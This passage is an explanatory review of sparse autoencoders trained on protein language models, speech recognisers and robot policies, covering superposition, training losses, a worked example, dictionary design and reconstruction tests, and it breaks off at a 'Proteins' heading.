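# Sparse autoencoders on protein language models, speech recognisers and robot policies

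## What a sparse autoencoder does, and the three kinds of model it is applied to

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to find out what the larger one represents. Every layer of the larger network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each position of its input, such as each word of a text or each short slice of a recording. The SAE learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, from many examples, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a particular input. Researchers hope that features will correspond to things a person can name, such as a binding site in a protein, laughter in a recording, or a robot's gripper closing on a cup.

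Most work on SAEs has dealt with text models. Since 2024 researchers have also trained them on protein language models, which predict the amino acids in protein sequences; on speech models, which turn audio into text or into vectors that other audio systems can use; and on vision-language-action policies (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these networks are transformers, like text models. In a transformer, each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. An SAE can therefore attach to a robot policy in much the same way as to a chatbot, but the similarity does not extend to finding out what its features mean.

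### Superposition

Neurons, the single coordinates of an activation, are poor units for reading a network, though they are the obvious ones to try. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and we can infer very little about the input from knowing that it is active.

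The usual explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more quantities than it has coordinates. A layer of 512 coordinates has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. If each quantity has its own direction, any single coordinate takes part in representing many quantities. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, the quantities interfere, and the presence of one looks like the faint presence of another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that interference does little harm when the quantities are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom present at the same time and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint false signals.

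They showed this in a network small enough to draw. It squeezes a vector x of made-up features into fewer coordinates h and then tries to recover it:

h = W x,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two coordinates, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when features were nearly always present. When features were rare, it stored more than two, no longer all at right angles. In further runs with twenty features and five coordinates, the extra features first appeared as pairs pointing in opposite directions. A purely linear version never stored more features than it had coordinates. So superposition can arise from ordinary training, although Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

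Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word correctly and guesses among three words in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Responding to two features therefore gives a lower loss, even though no two features are ever present together. This persuaded the group that forcing a language model to use few neurons at a time would not make its neurons readable, and that it was better to decompose the activations of a finished model.

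Protein models seem to have the same problem. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared neurons and SAE features of the protein model ESM-2 with biological labels. At most 46 of the 320 neurons in a layer clearly matched a label, compared with up to 2,548 of 10,240 features. They call this strong evidence of superposition. Much of the gap exists because there are 32 times as many features as neurons; the shares that matched were 25 and 14 per cent respectively. The rise in the number of different labels matched, from 15 with neurons to 143 with features, is better evidence, though having more features also gives more chances of a match.

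### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which yields the code f: one number per feature, zero or positive. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix D, whose columns d₁, d₂ and so on are the feature directions, and adds a bias of its own:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Where there are more directions than coordinates, endlessly many codes would rebuild the same activation. Training has to favour those with few features on. The early SAEs did this with a loss of two terms:

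L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Minimising the squared error makes the reconstruction more faithful, and minimising the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths, makes the code sparser. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length, usually one, or training could cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

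Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so the penalty uses the sum of the features' strengths instead. This penalises strength as well as number, and so pulls every active feature towards zero, an effect known as shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest values of the code and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and k sets the sparsity directly, whereas λ has to be tuned by trial and error. TopK also reconstructed better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity. Avoiding shrinkage is still the reason people give for choosing TopK, for instance in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models.

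TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to the batch, the group of activations that training handles at one time. With 4,096 activations in a batch and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch, wherever they fall. Some activations then used a single feature and others more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, used very few. Because a feature's value depends on which other inputs share the batch, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set it by averaging the smallest surviving value over a number of batches. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and those below become zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,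 describes the same procedure.

Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, which never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features died without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

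All three designs have been used outside text. Simon and Zou used the L1 penalty for proteins. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) tried several designs for audio in *AudioSAE* and found BatchTopK slightly better. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used TopK with the extra loss for robots in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Their dictionaries range from about as wide as the activation to 32 times as wide.

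None of these losses measures whether a feature is meaningful or how the larger network uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent test. But a low loss by itself is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each one, and would reveal no structure.

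### An example by hand

Take an activation with two coordinates, x = (2.92, 4.06), and a dictionary of four directions, each of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (0, 1),  d₃ = (0.6, 0.8),  d₄ = (−0.8, 0.6)

The expansion factor, the number of features divided by the width of the activation, is two. In this example, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). All biases are zero, so each feature's value is the inner product of its direction with x. For d₃ that is 0.6 × 2.92 + 0.8 × 4.06 = 5.00, and the four values are 2.92, 4.06, 5.00 and 0.10.

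All four are positive, so ReLU alone leaves them unchanged. The decoder then returns (5.84, 8.12), exactly twice x, because d₁ and d₂ together rebuild x and so do d₃ and d₄. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5.00. The code is then (0, 0, 5, 0), and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is (−0.08, 0.06), with a squared length of 0.01.

If only the third feature is on, with strength f, and λ = 1, the loss with the L1 penalty is 0.01 + (5 − f)² + f. This is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2 = 4.5, whereas without the penalty it would be smallest at f = 5.

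| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss with L1 penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.92, 4.06, 5.00, 0.10) | (5.84, 8.12) | 25.01 | 37.09 |
| (2.92, 4.06, 0, 0) | (2.92, 4.06) | 0 | 6.98 |
| (0, 0, 5.00, 0) | (3.00, 4.00) | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| (0, 0, 4.50, 0) | (2.70, 3.60) | 0.26 | 4.76 |

No code for this activation is better than the one in the last row. The penalty leads to the right single direction but lowers its strength by a tenth, an effect called shrinkage.

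The code in the second row rebuilds x without error but still ranks below the sparser codes. If the network had produced x by switching on two separate quantities along d₁ and d₂, the SAE would show one quantity along d₃ instead, and the mistake would not be visible in the numbers. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network works, and it has to be tested by other means.

### Origins in text models

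Cunningham and colleagues trace the mathematics of SAEs to sparse dictionary learning and to work that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1997 on sparse codes as a possible strategy of the visual cortex. After work on toy models in 2022 made superposition a concrete hypothesis, several groups tried SAEs on language models at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues reported results on the small Pythia models in September 2023. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported results on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, from which they extracted dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Simon and Zou applied the method to protein models late that year, and the speech and robot studies by Aparin, Swann and their colleagues date from 2026. By then, results on the usefulness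 of SAEs for text were mixed.

### Protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the twenty common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. A protein language model treats each residue as a token, just as a text model treats a word or part of a word, so it has one activation per residue in every layer.

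ESM-2 is trained to predict residues hidden at random from a protein sequence, with a loss equal to the sum of −log p(hidden residue | visible residues). Most text models predict the next word from the words before it, but ESM-2 uses the residues on both sides of a gap. This suits proteins, since the role of a residue depends on the chain in both directions. In collagen-like stretches, for example, the amino acid glycine recurs at every third place, so a visible glycine makes another likely three places further on. The family runs from 8 million to 15 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 65 million distinct sequences, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*. Simon and Zou used the smallest member, which has six layers. They also cite evidence that such models mostly store patterns of residues that evolution has preserved together, and learn little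 of the physics of folding. A feature that activates on a binding site may therefore be recognising a family of related proteins.

A standard SAE needs one vector per position. Programs that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, such as Boltz-2, also keep a vector for every pair of positions, which makes 90,000 pair vectors for a chain of 300 residues. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard SAEs do not transfer cleanly to such programs. It compresses the pair vectors into one summary per position before applying the SAE.

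### Speech models

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, a speech model with an audio encoder and a text decoder, which are unrelated to the encoder and decoder of an SAE. Whisper cuts audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A first stage halves the number of columns, so the encoder works on 1,500 frames per segment, each a vector for 20 milliseconds of sound. The decoder writes the transcript token by token, using the encoder's output and the text so far. Special tokens control whether it transcribes or translates, and it has another token to indicate that nobody is speaking. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet.

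HuBERT has no text decoder and needs no transcripts for its initial training. Speech, unlike text and proteins, has no given list of units and no marks showing where one unit ends and the next begins, so Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, created their own labels. They used a standard clustering method to sort the frames into 100 groups by simple acoustic measurements, then hid some frames from the network and trained it to predict their groups. They then clustered the activations of this first network into 500 groups and trained again on these better labels. The smaller version learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks. To make HuBERT transcribe speech, one has to replace its output layer and train it further on recordings with transcripts.

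Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. Both encoders have 12 layers of width 768 and produce one vector per 20 milliseconds of audio, which makes them easy to compare.

### Robot policies

OpenVLA is a language model that outputs robot movements. An image encoder turns the camera picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts these to the format of word vectors, and the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, processes them together with the instruction. A robot arm needs continuous values, but a language model emits tokens from a fixed vocabulary, a mismatch that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a UR5 robot arm, calls a central challenge of the design. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the developers divided each of the seven dimensions of an action into 256 equal bins, which cover the range between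 the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. If that range runs from −1 to 1, a bin is about 0.008 wide. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 free places, so they replaced its 256 least-used tokens with the bins. They then trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction on 970,000 robot demonstrations.

The π models generate continuous movements instead, and *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) treats this as the main difference between these policies. π0.5 combines a backbone, the vision-language model PaliGemma, with a smaller transformer called the action expert. In the earlier π0, the expert had 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters (*π0*, 2024). The expert produces a chunk of 50 successive actions by flow matching. In training, it receives a demonstrated chunk mixed with random noise and learns to predict the direction from the noisy chunk to the clean one.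 In use, it starts from pure noise and turns it into a chunk of actions by taking small steps in the directions it predicts.

*π0.5* (2025) specifies that information passes from the backbone to the expert but never back. An SAE on the backbone can therefore capture what the model has extracted from the scene and the instruction, but nothing about the action chunk that the expert is refining. OpenVLA instead passes images, words and actions through the same layers.

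### What text provides

Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a text model that was active almost only at apostrophes. When they removed it from the activation, the model's prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English, fell most. Anyone who reads English can check this finding in a minute, because the model's inputs and outputs are both readable. Text also provides a very large supply of training data. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and found that more data made features sharper, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens.

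Protein language models still provide plenty of data for training SAEs. Simon and Zou drew on 5 million sequences, and the training steps they report amount to about a billion residue activations for each SAE. However, both the inputs and the outputs are hard to interpret. A protein sequence is made of letters, but no one can spot a zinc-binding site in it at a glance, and Simon and Zou note that interpreting biological features takes expert knowledge. In the output, it is easy to see that glycine has become more probable at some position, but finding out whether the altered protein would still fold requires a laboratory experiment.

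Speech is a mixed case. A person can listen to the input, but a single frame is too short to recognise. Aparin and colleagues had to join active frames into two-second clips before a captioning program could describe them. Whisper outputs text, which a person can read, but HuBERT by itself outputs only cluster numbers. These SAEs also had less training data. Their 2,800 hours of audio contain about 500 million frames, a sixteenth of what Bricken and colleagues used, and neighbouring frames are often nearly the same sound.

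A robot policy takes a video and a sentence as input, both easy for a person to follow. But one image seldom shows what a feature responds to, so Swann and colleagues analyse the whole sequence of observations and actions. The output is a list of motor values, and learning what they mean requires running the robot or a simulation, where each action changes what the camera records next. Data is the scarcest aid to interpretation. According to *OpenVLA*, even the largest robot manipulation datasets have 100,000 to 1 million examples, and LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which Swann and colleagues did much of their work, has 130 tasks. Each demonstration has well over a hundred time steps, which gives enough activations but not enough variety. If a feature is active in only one kitchen scene, it is hard to tell whether it represents that scene or something more general that appears only there.

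## Choosing the activations and the dictionary

Before training an SAE, researchers choose a layer, the positions at which to record its activations, whether to average over those positions, the size of the dictionary, and how many features may be active at once. These choices differ a great deal, even for the same network. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same two networks and also used LIBERO tasks, but mostly chose different settings. The table compares both groups' settings with those used for proteins and speech. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy.

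| Study | Model | Training data | Width → features (expansion factor) | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2 | 5 million proteins, one vector per residue | 320 → 10,240 (32) | depends on the L1 penalty |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper-small, HuBERT-base | about 2,800 hours of audio, one vector per frame | 768 → 6,144 (8) | 50 on average |
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5, backbone | 273,465 time steps of LIBERO, one averaged vector each | 2,048 → 2,048 (1) | 100 |
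| Swann and colleagues | π0.5, action expert | the same | 1,024 → 1,024 (1) | 64 |
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA | 50 rollouts per LIBERO task, one vector per token | 4,096 → 32,768 (8); 3 to 8 per cent live in the deeper layers | 64 on average |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, backbone | the same | 2,048 → 2,048 (1); almost all live | 64 on average |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, action expert | the same | 1,024 → 1,024 (1); 15 to 97 per cent live | 64 on average |

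### Layer and position

Most SAE studies of text models used one middle layer or a few neighbouring ones. Swann and colleagues took four evenly spaced layers from each half of π0.5, the backbone and the action expert. In the backbone, first-layer features stayed close to the raw input, and layers 5 and 11 had the clearest features. In the action expert, features marked phases of a movement, separated by grasps. Aparin and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by training on every encoder layer.

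The action expert in π0.5 receives information from each backbone layer through quantities that the layer computes from its input, so nothing uses the last layer's output. Jin and colleagues excluded it for this reason. Swann and colleagues trained an SAE on it, but changing the SAE's features cannot change what the robot does.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features. For OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues recorded activations while the model processed the image and instruction, and Jin and colleagues recorded them while it generated the action tokens. For the action expert, which turns noise into movement in several steps, Swann and colleagues used only the final step and Jin and colleagues used every step. Swann and colleagues took their activations from LIBERO's training demonstrations, whereas Jin and colleagues ran the policies themselves, and OpenVLA failed in about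 a third of its attempts. An SAE can learn features only for situations in its training data, so one trained on the policies' own runs is more likely to have a feature for a fumbled grasp.

Some positions hold no input. π0.5 has positions for three cameras, but LIBERO uses only two. Jin and colleagues trained on every position of the backbone and found that the SAEs explained 96 to 99.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer. When they left out the absent camera and the padding after the text, the range was 85 to 99.5 per cent. The empty positions had probably made the reconstruction look better than it was.

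For speech, the mixture of sounds matters as much as the position. Aparin and colleagues gave extra weight to small collections of noises, laughter, coughs and similar sounds so that the SAE would learn features for them. An average batch was about 40 per cent speech, 45 per cent music and 15 per cent other sounds. The number of music features in such a dictionary depends partly on this mixture, so it is weak evidence of how much of Whisper's capacity is used for music.

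### Pooling

Single residues and frames are reasonable units to interpret, but a robot policy splits each moment into many tokens. At each time step, π0.5's backbone has 768 image tokens, 256 for each camera, plus tokens for the instruction and the robot's state. Swann and colleagues averaged all of them into one vector per time step (mean pooling) before training the SAE.

They average the activations over the tokens in each time step for two reasons. First, the policy pairs one observation with one action at each time step, so a time step is the natural unit for explaining behaviour, and a single image patch carries little meaning. Second, averaging saves storage. They wanted to analyse 2,000 episodes, with 567,088 time steps in total, from DROID, a large set of robot recordings made in many real places. At 768 tokens per step, 2,048 numbers per token and four bytes per number, the activations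 from a single layer take about 3.5 terabytes. The averaged vectors take less than 5 gigabytes.

However, averaging changes what an SAE can find. Suppose a feature has strength 8 at one image token and is off at the other 767. It adds only 8/768, or about 0.01, to the average, while a feature with strength 1 at every token adds 1. The average therefore favours features spread across the picture, such as those of the background, over those of a small object. This could make features look more closely tied to single scenes than they are. The instruction also has little effect on the average, because it has only about 21 tokens, less than 3 per cent of the total. And since the average includes every feature that is on at any token, it is less sparse than the individual token vectors, which is a problem because the SAE relies on sparsity.

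These effects are smaller if the transformer has already copied important information to many tokens. The averaged vectors did yield features for grasping and carrying. Swann and colleagues also tried using one averaged vector per camera and a separate vector for each text token, and found the results promising but generally harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues did not pool, and cite evidence that a policy's actions are preserved after reconstruction only if the SAE is applied to each token separately.

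Researchers can limit storage without pooling by keeping only a sample of the tokens. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses about 52 million separate token vectors, spread evenly over 45,344 episodes. These vectors take up about 0.4 terabytes at the width of π0.5's backbone. Swann and colleagues had about 90 times fewer vectors for DROID, from less than a twentieth as many episodes.

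Pooling can also come after the SAE. To study whole recordings, Aparin and colleagues took each feature's highest value across all frames. This leaves the dictionary unchanged and does not dilute the signal from a short event.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and dead features

Aparin and colleagues compared expansion factors of 8 and 32, with k, the average number of active features, between 25 and 200. Reconstruction hardly differed between the two dictionary sizes, though for HuBERT the smaller one was slightly better when few features were active. The larger dictionary had more live features in total, but they made up a smaller share of it. They chose a factor of 8 and k = 50 as the best compromise.

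For robot policies, Swann and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had far more dead features and were no easier to interpret, so they used an expansion factor of 1 for π0.5 and only 0.5 for OpenVLA. But if π0.5 relies heavily on superposition, a dictionary no wider than the activation must miss many of its features or merge them with others.

They attribute the dead features to the small size of robot datasets. Under TopK, the main loss adjusts a feature only when it is among the k strongest for some activation, so a feature that is never among them does not improve. How many features get used depends on how varied the activations are. The 273,465 time steps from LIBERO come from 1,693 episodes of 40 tasks in about 20 scenes, and successive time steps look almost the same. Even at an expansion factor of 1 there are more features (2,048) than episodes, and at 8 (16,384 features) there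 would be almost ten per episode. The number of time steps is less of a problem, because with k = 100 each feature could be on for an average of 13,000 time steps at the smaller size and about 1,700 at the larger.

Lack of variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of live features also varies between layers that process the same rollouts. In the OpenVLA dictionaries of Jin and colleagues, 94 per cent of the features were live at layer 0, but only 3.1 per cent at layer 16, 3.4 per cent at layer 24 and 8.0 per cent at layer 31, even though the loss included the extra term for reviving dead features. Each dictionary was nominally eight times as wide as the 4,096-coordinate activation, but the three deeper layers had only about 1,000, 1,100 and 2,600 live features.

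A smaller dictionary did not always help either. At layer 5 of π0.5's action expert, with an expansion factor of 1, only 15 per cent of the features (about 150) were live, but they explained 99.7 per cent of the variance. This may be because a few very large coordinates or tokens account for most of the variance, so a few features are enough for a low loss and the others receive little useful training. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* guards against a similar problem by discarding the 1 to 5 per cent of tokens with extreme lengths and subtracting the average vector at each position.

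The reported shares of live and dead features are only roughly comparable because the definitions differ. Jin and colleagues count a feature as live if it activates in at least one rollout, while Swann and colleagues count it as dead after 500 training steps without activation.

Dead features also distort comparisons of sparsity. The speech SAEs use 50 of 6,144 features at a time, less than 1 per cent, and Swann and colleagues use 100 of 2,048, about 5 per cent. The OpenVLA SAEs use 64 of 32,768, or 0.2 per cent, but at layer 16 only about 1,000 features are live, and 64 is more than 6 per cent of those.

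### What each design assumes about concepts

No choice of size or k helps if the network does not represent things as sparse, separate directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which arrangements of concepts each kind of SAE can capture. They looked at the region of activations in which a feature is on. For a ReLU feature with encoder direction w and bias b, this is where

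w · x + b > 0

This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a ReLU feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant in which each feature has its own threshold, and of BatchTopK when it uses a fixed threshold after training.

With TopK, whether a feature is on also depends on the values of the other features. The region where a feature is on is a set of pyramids, so TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But fixing the number of active features amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

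A flat boundary can fail when one category lies between two others. For example, a speech model might place quiet, medium and loud sounds at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A feature with a threshold of 2.5 picks out the loud sounds, but no single threshold picks out only the medium ones, because any boundary that includes them also includes either the quiet or the loud ones. This is a problem if the network treats medium sounds as a separate category, but not necessarily if the aim is to measure loudness, since the strength of one feature can do that.

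Hindupur and colleagues first tested their analysis on artificial data. They made clusters of two-dimensional points at different distances from the centre, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of a cluster's points that activate the feature with the share of the feature's activations that fall in that cluster. A perfect match scores 1. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK features did somewhat poorly on both.

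In a second test, five clusters filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster filled. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted by using more features for larger clusters.

The same paper also introduces SpaDE, an SAE without either restriction. It stores a reference point for each feature and activates the features whose points are nearest to the activation, so the number of active features can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters of the first test. It also had the most specific features on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on the image model DINOv2.

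Hindupur and colleagues do not recommend SpaDE for everything, because it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into needlessly narrow pieces. They also chose artificial clusters that break the assumptions of the usual designs, and considered only concepts that exclude one another. Their tests don't show how many concepts in a protein, speech or robot model have shapes that break those assumptions. But they do show that a concept's absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it, and that SAEs with similar reconstruction error can produce different lists of concepts.

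### Quantities that need several dimensions

Pitch, the height of an arm and the opening of a gripper vary continuously, and a network may represent such a quantity as a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose it represents the rotation θ of a robot's wrist as a point on a circle, cos θ d₁ + sin θ d₂. If only one feature is active at a time, an SAE needs separate directions to cover the circle. Eight evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 15 per cent of the squared length, and sixteen leave up to 4 per cent. Each feature then stands for a range of angles, and someone inspecting the features one at a time may not notice that they all represent the same quantity.

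*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* gives each feature several directions instead. In a block-sparse featurizer, a feature's strength is a short list of numbers, such as three, and the decoder multiplies each by its own direction. Training keeps the k blocks whose lists, treated as vectors, are longest and sets the rest to zero. The length shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block shows which value it has. A block of two numbers could represent the whole circle in the wrist example without error.

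The study found such blocks in several robot policies. In MolmoAct2, one block tracked both the gripper's opening and which side of it was in view, while an ordinary SAE used a separate feature for each side. In π0.5, another block tracked the position of the robot's hand in space, although the policy receives only joint angles. This block was active mainly on unused image tokens near the robot's base, so averaging over all tokens would weaken its signal.

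The comparison with ordinary SAEs is fair in most respects. Both methods used the same data and training, and each code had 63 active numbers, either as 63 single features or as 21 blocks of three. The best single block predicted ten measures of robot state and task progress more accurately, on average, than the best single SAE feature, especially in the middle and later layers. Part of this advantage arises because a block supplies three numbers for the prediction and a feature supplies only one.

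In blocks of 16 dimensions, the variation was concentrated in about five, so larger blocks were not simply using all the dimensions available. The study also uses blocks to steer robots. Ordinary SAEs did better on some measures, both there and elsewhere in the study.

It also tries a different training loss. The usual squared error weights all directions of the activation equally, although some hardly affect the robot's action. If g is the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the activation, a reconstruction error e changes the log-probability by about e · g. Training on the average of (e · g)², plus a small share of the usual squared error, reconstructed the activations less accurately but better preserved the probabilities of the recorded actions.

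In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the compressed codes of three audio systems. They divided continuous quantities into steps, with 66 notes for pitch and 20 levels each for loudness and timbre, and trained a linear classifier to predict the step from the SAE's features. It was right 75 to 87 per cent of the time for pitch, but only 17 to 63 per cent for loudness and 17 to 46 per cent for timbre. Because the classifier uses all the features together, its success with pitch shows that the information is easy to extract from the SAE's features, but not whether one feature, a small group or hundreds of them carry it.

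### Pairs of residues

The structure-prediction program Boltz-2 has a vector of 384 numbers for each position and a vector of 128 numbers for each pair of positions. The large number of pair vectors is one problem. Another is that an SAE trained on the pair vectors alone would miss anything that the program represents partly in the pairs and partly in the single positions.

PairSAE, the method of Migliorini and colleagues, arranges all the pair vectors of a protein in a block of numbers with a row and a column for each position. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table, then gives each position 64 numbers for its role as the first member of a pair and 64 for its role as the second. PairSAE joins these 128 numbers to the position's own 384 and encodes the result with a dictionary of 16,384 features, an expansion factor of 32. From the code hᵢ of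 each position i it rebuilds both kinds of vector:

position i: ŝᵢ = S hᵢ + a

pair i, j: ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + c

S, R and C are learned matrices, and a and c are biases. To save time, each training step reconstructs only one randomly chosen pair per position.

The second equation keeps the number of features manageable but limits what PairSAE can express. It makes every pair vector a sum of one part from each partner, so ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ always equals ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂. Suppose residue 1 is bonded to 2, and 3 to 4. A quantity that is 1 for bonded pairs and 0 for others adds up to 2 on the left side of this equality and 0 on the right, so the decoder cannot reproduce it. PairSAE can represent that a residue is bonded, but not to which partner. For example, one of its features marks residues in disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a protein, with an F1 of 0.79.

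PairSAE computes the decomposition separately for each protein, and the sign of each pattern is arbitrary. The same number may therefore mean different things in two proteins.

In the two layers that Migliorini and colleagues tested, 29 and 24 per cent of the biological labels had at least one feature that matched them with a per-residue F1 of 0.5 or more. For single neurons in the last layer of a larger ESM-2 model, the figure was 0.8 per cent. The two results differ in the model, the use of an SAE and the use of pair information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Training an ordinary SAE on Boltz-2's position vectors would show how much the pair information contributes.

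### Activations that are not sparse

Aparin and colleagues also tried an SAE on EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but dropped it. It had about as many live features as the activation had dimensions, whereas the SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT kept at least twice as many. They concluded that EnCodec's activations were not sparse enough for the method. This may be because EnCodec has to reproduce the sound from a small code, which favours using all of the code all the time, whereas a network that recognises speech can discard much of the audio.

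Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on EnCodec, using an L1 penalty and about 31 hours of music and singing. Between 55 and 95 per cent of the features were off at any moment, depending on the settings. Even the sparsest version, with 16,384 features, had about 800 active at once, compared with 50 in the speech SAEs. More than 99 per cent of the features were off for WavTokenizer, another audio compressor, so compression does not always lead to dense codes.

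The dense code was still useful. Paek and colleagues used the sparsest EnCodec version to raise the pitch, lower the loudness or brighten the tone of a recorded chord while largely preserving its other properties. They added the weights of their trained classifier to the code, which changes many features together. An SAE on such activations can provide features for a labelled classifier, but with 800 features active at every moment, naming them one by one is very unlikely to explain a sound.

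## Checking that the model still works on the reconstruction

SAEs are trained to reconstruct a network's activations, and most studies report how well they do this as the variance explained. A more direct test is to replace the activations with their reconstructions, run the rest of the network, and measure how well it performs its real task, such as transcribing speech. If performance falls sharply, the reconstructions are missing information the network needs, so the SAE's features cannot fully explain what the layer contributes.

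There are two ways to write an SAE's output back into the network. Full replacement gives the later layers only the reconstruction x̂. An error-keeping edit adds to the activation x only the difference that a change in the features makes:

full replacement: x_new = x̂

error-keeping edit: x_new = x + (x̂_edited − x̂)

If no feature changes, the second rule returns x itself, so the network behaves exactly as it would without the SAE, however bad the SAE is. Only full replacement tests the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues use it to check their SAEs, then switch to error-keeping edits to study single features. Such edits can show that a feature affects behaviour, but whatever the SAE failed to capture still reaches the later layers and may account for most of that behaviour.

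### Speech

Aparin and colleagues ran Whisper-small with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the output of its last encoder layer. The word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose from 5.1 to 5.2 per cent. The text decoder receives the audio only through this layer, so no information could bypass the SAE. For clean read speech, an average of 50 active features per frame therefore worked almost as well as the original 768 numbers.

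The test covers only one of the 12 encoder layers, and it uses clean speech, so features for noise, music or laughter are unlikely to affect the result. Whisper sometimes transcribes speech where there is none, but the group measured this only with the SAE already inserted, as the baseline for steering.

HuBERT does not produce a transcript that can be scored. For this kind of model, Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers on the reconstructed activations to recognise gender, background noise, accent and emotion. These classifiers did as well as ones trained on the original activations, and sometimes better on emotion. This is a weaker test than running the rest of the network on the reconstruction, because a newly trained classifier can adapt to a consistent distortion, while the network's own later layers cannot.

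### Proteins

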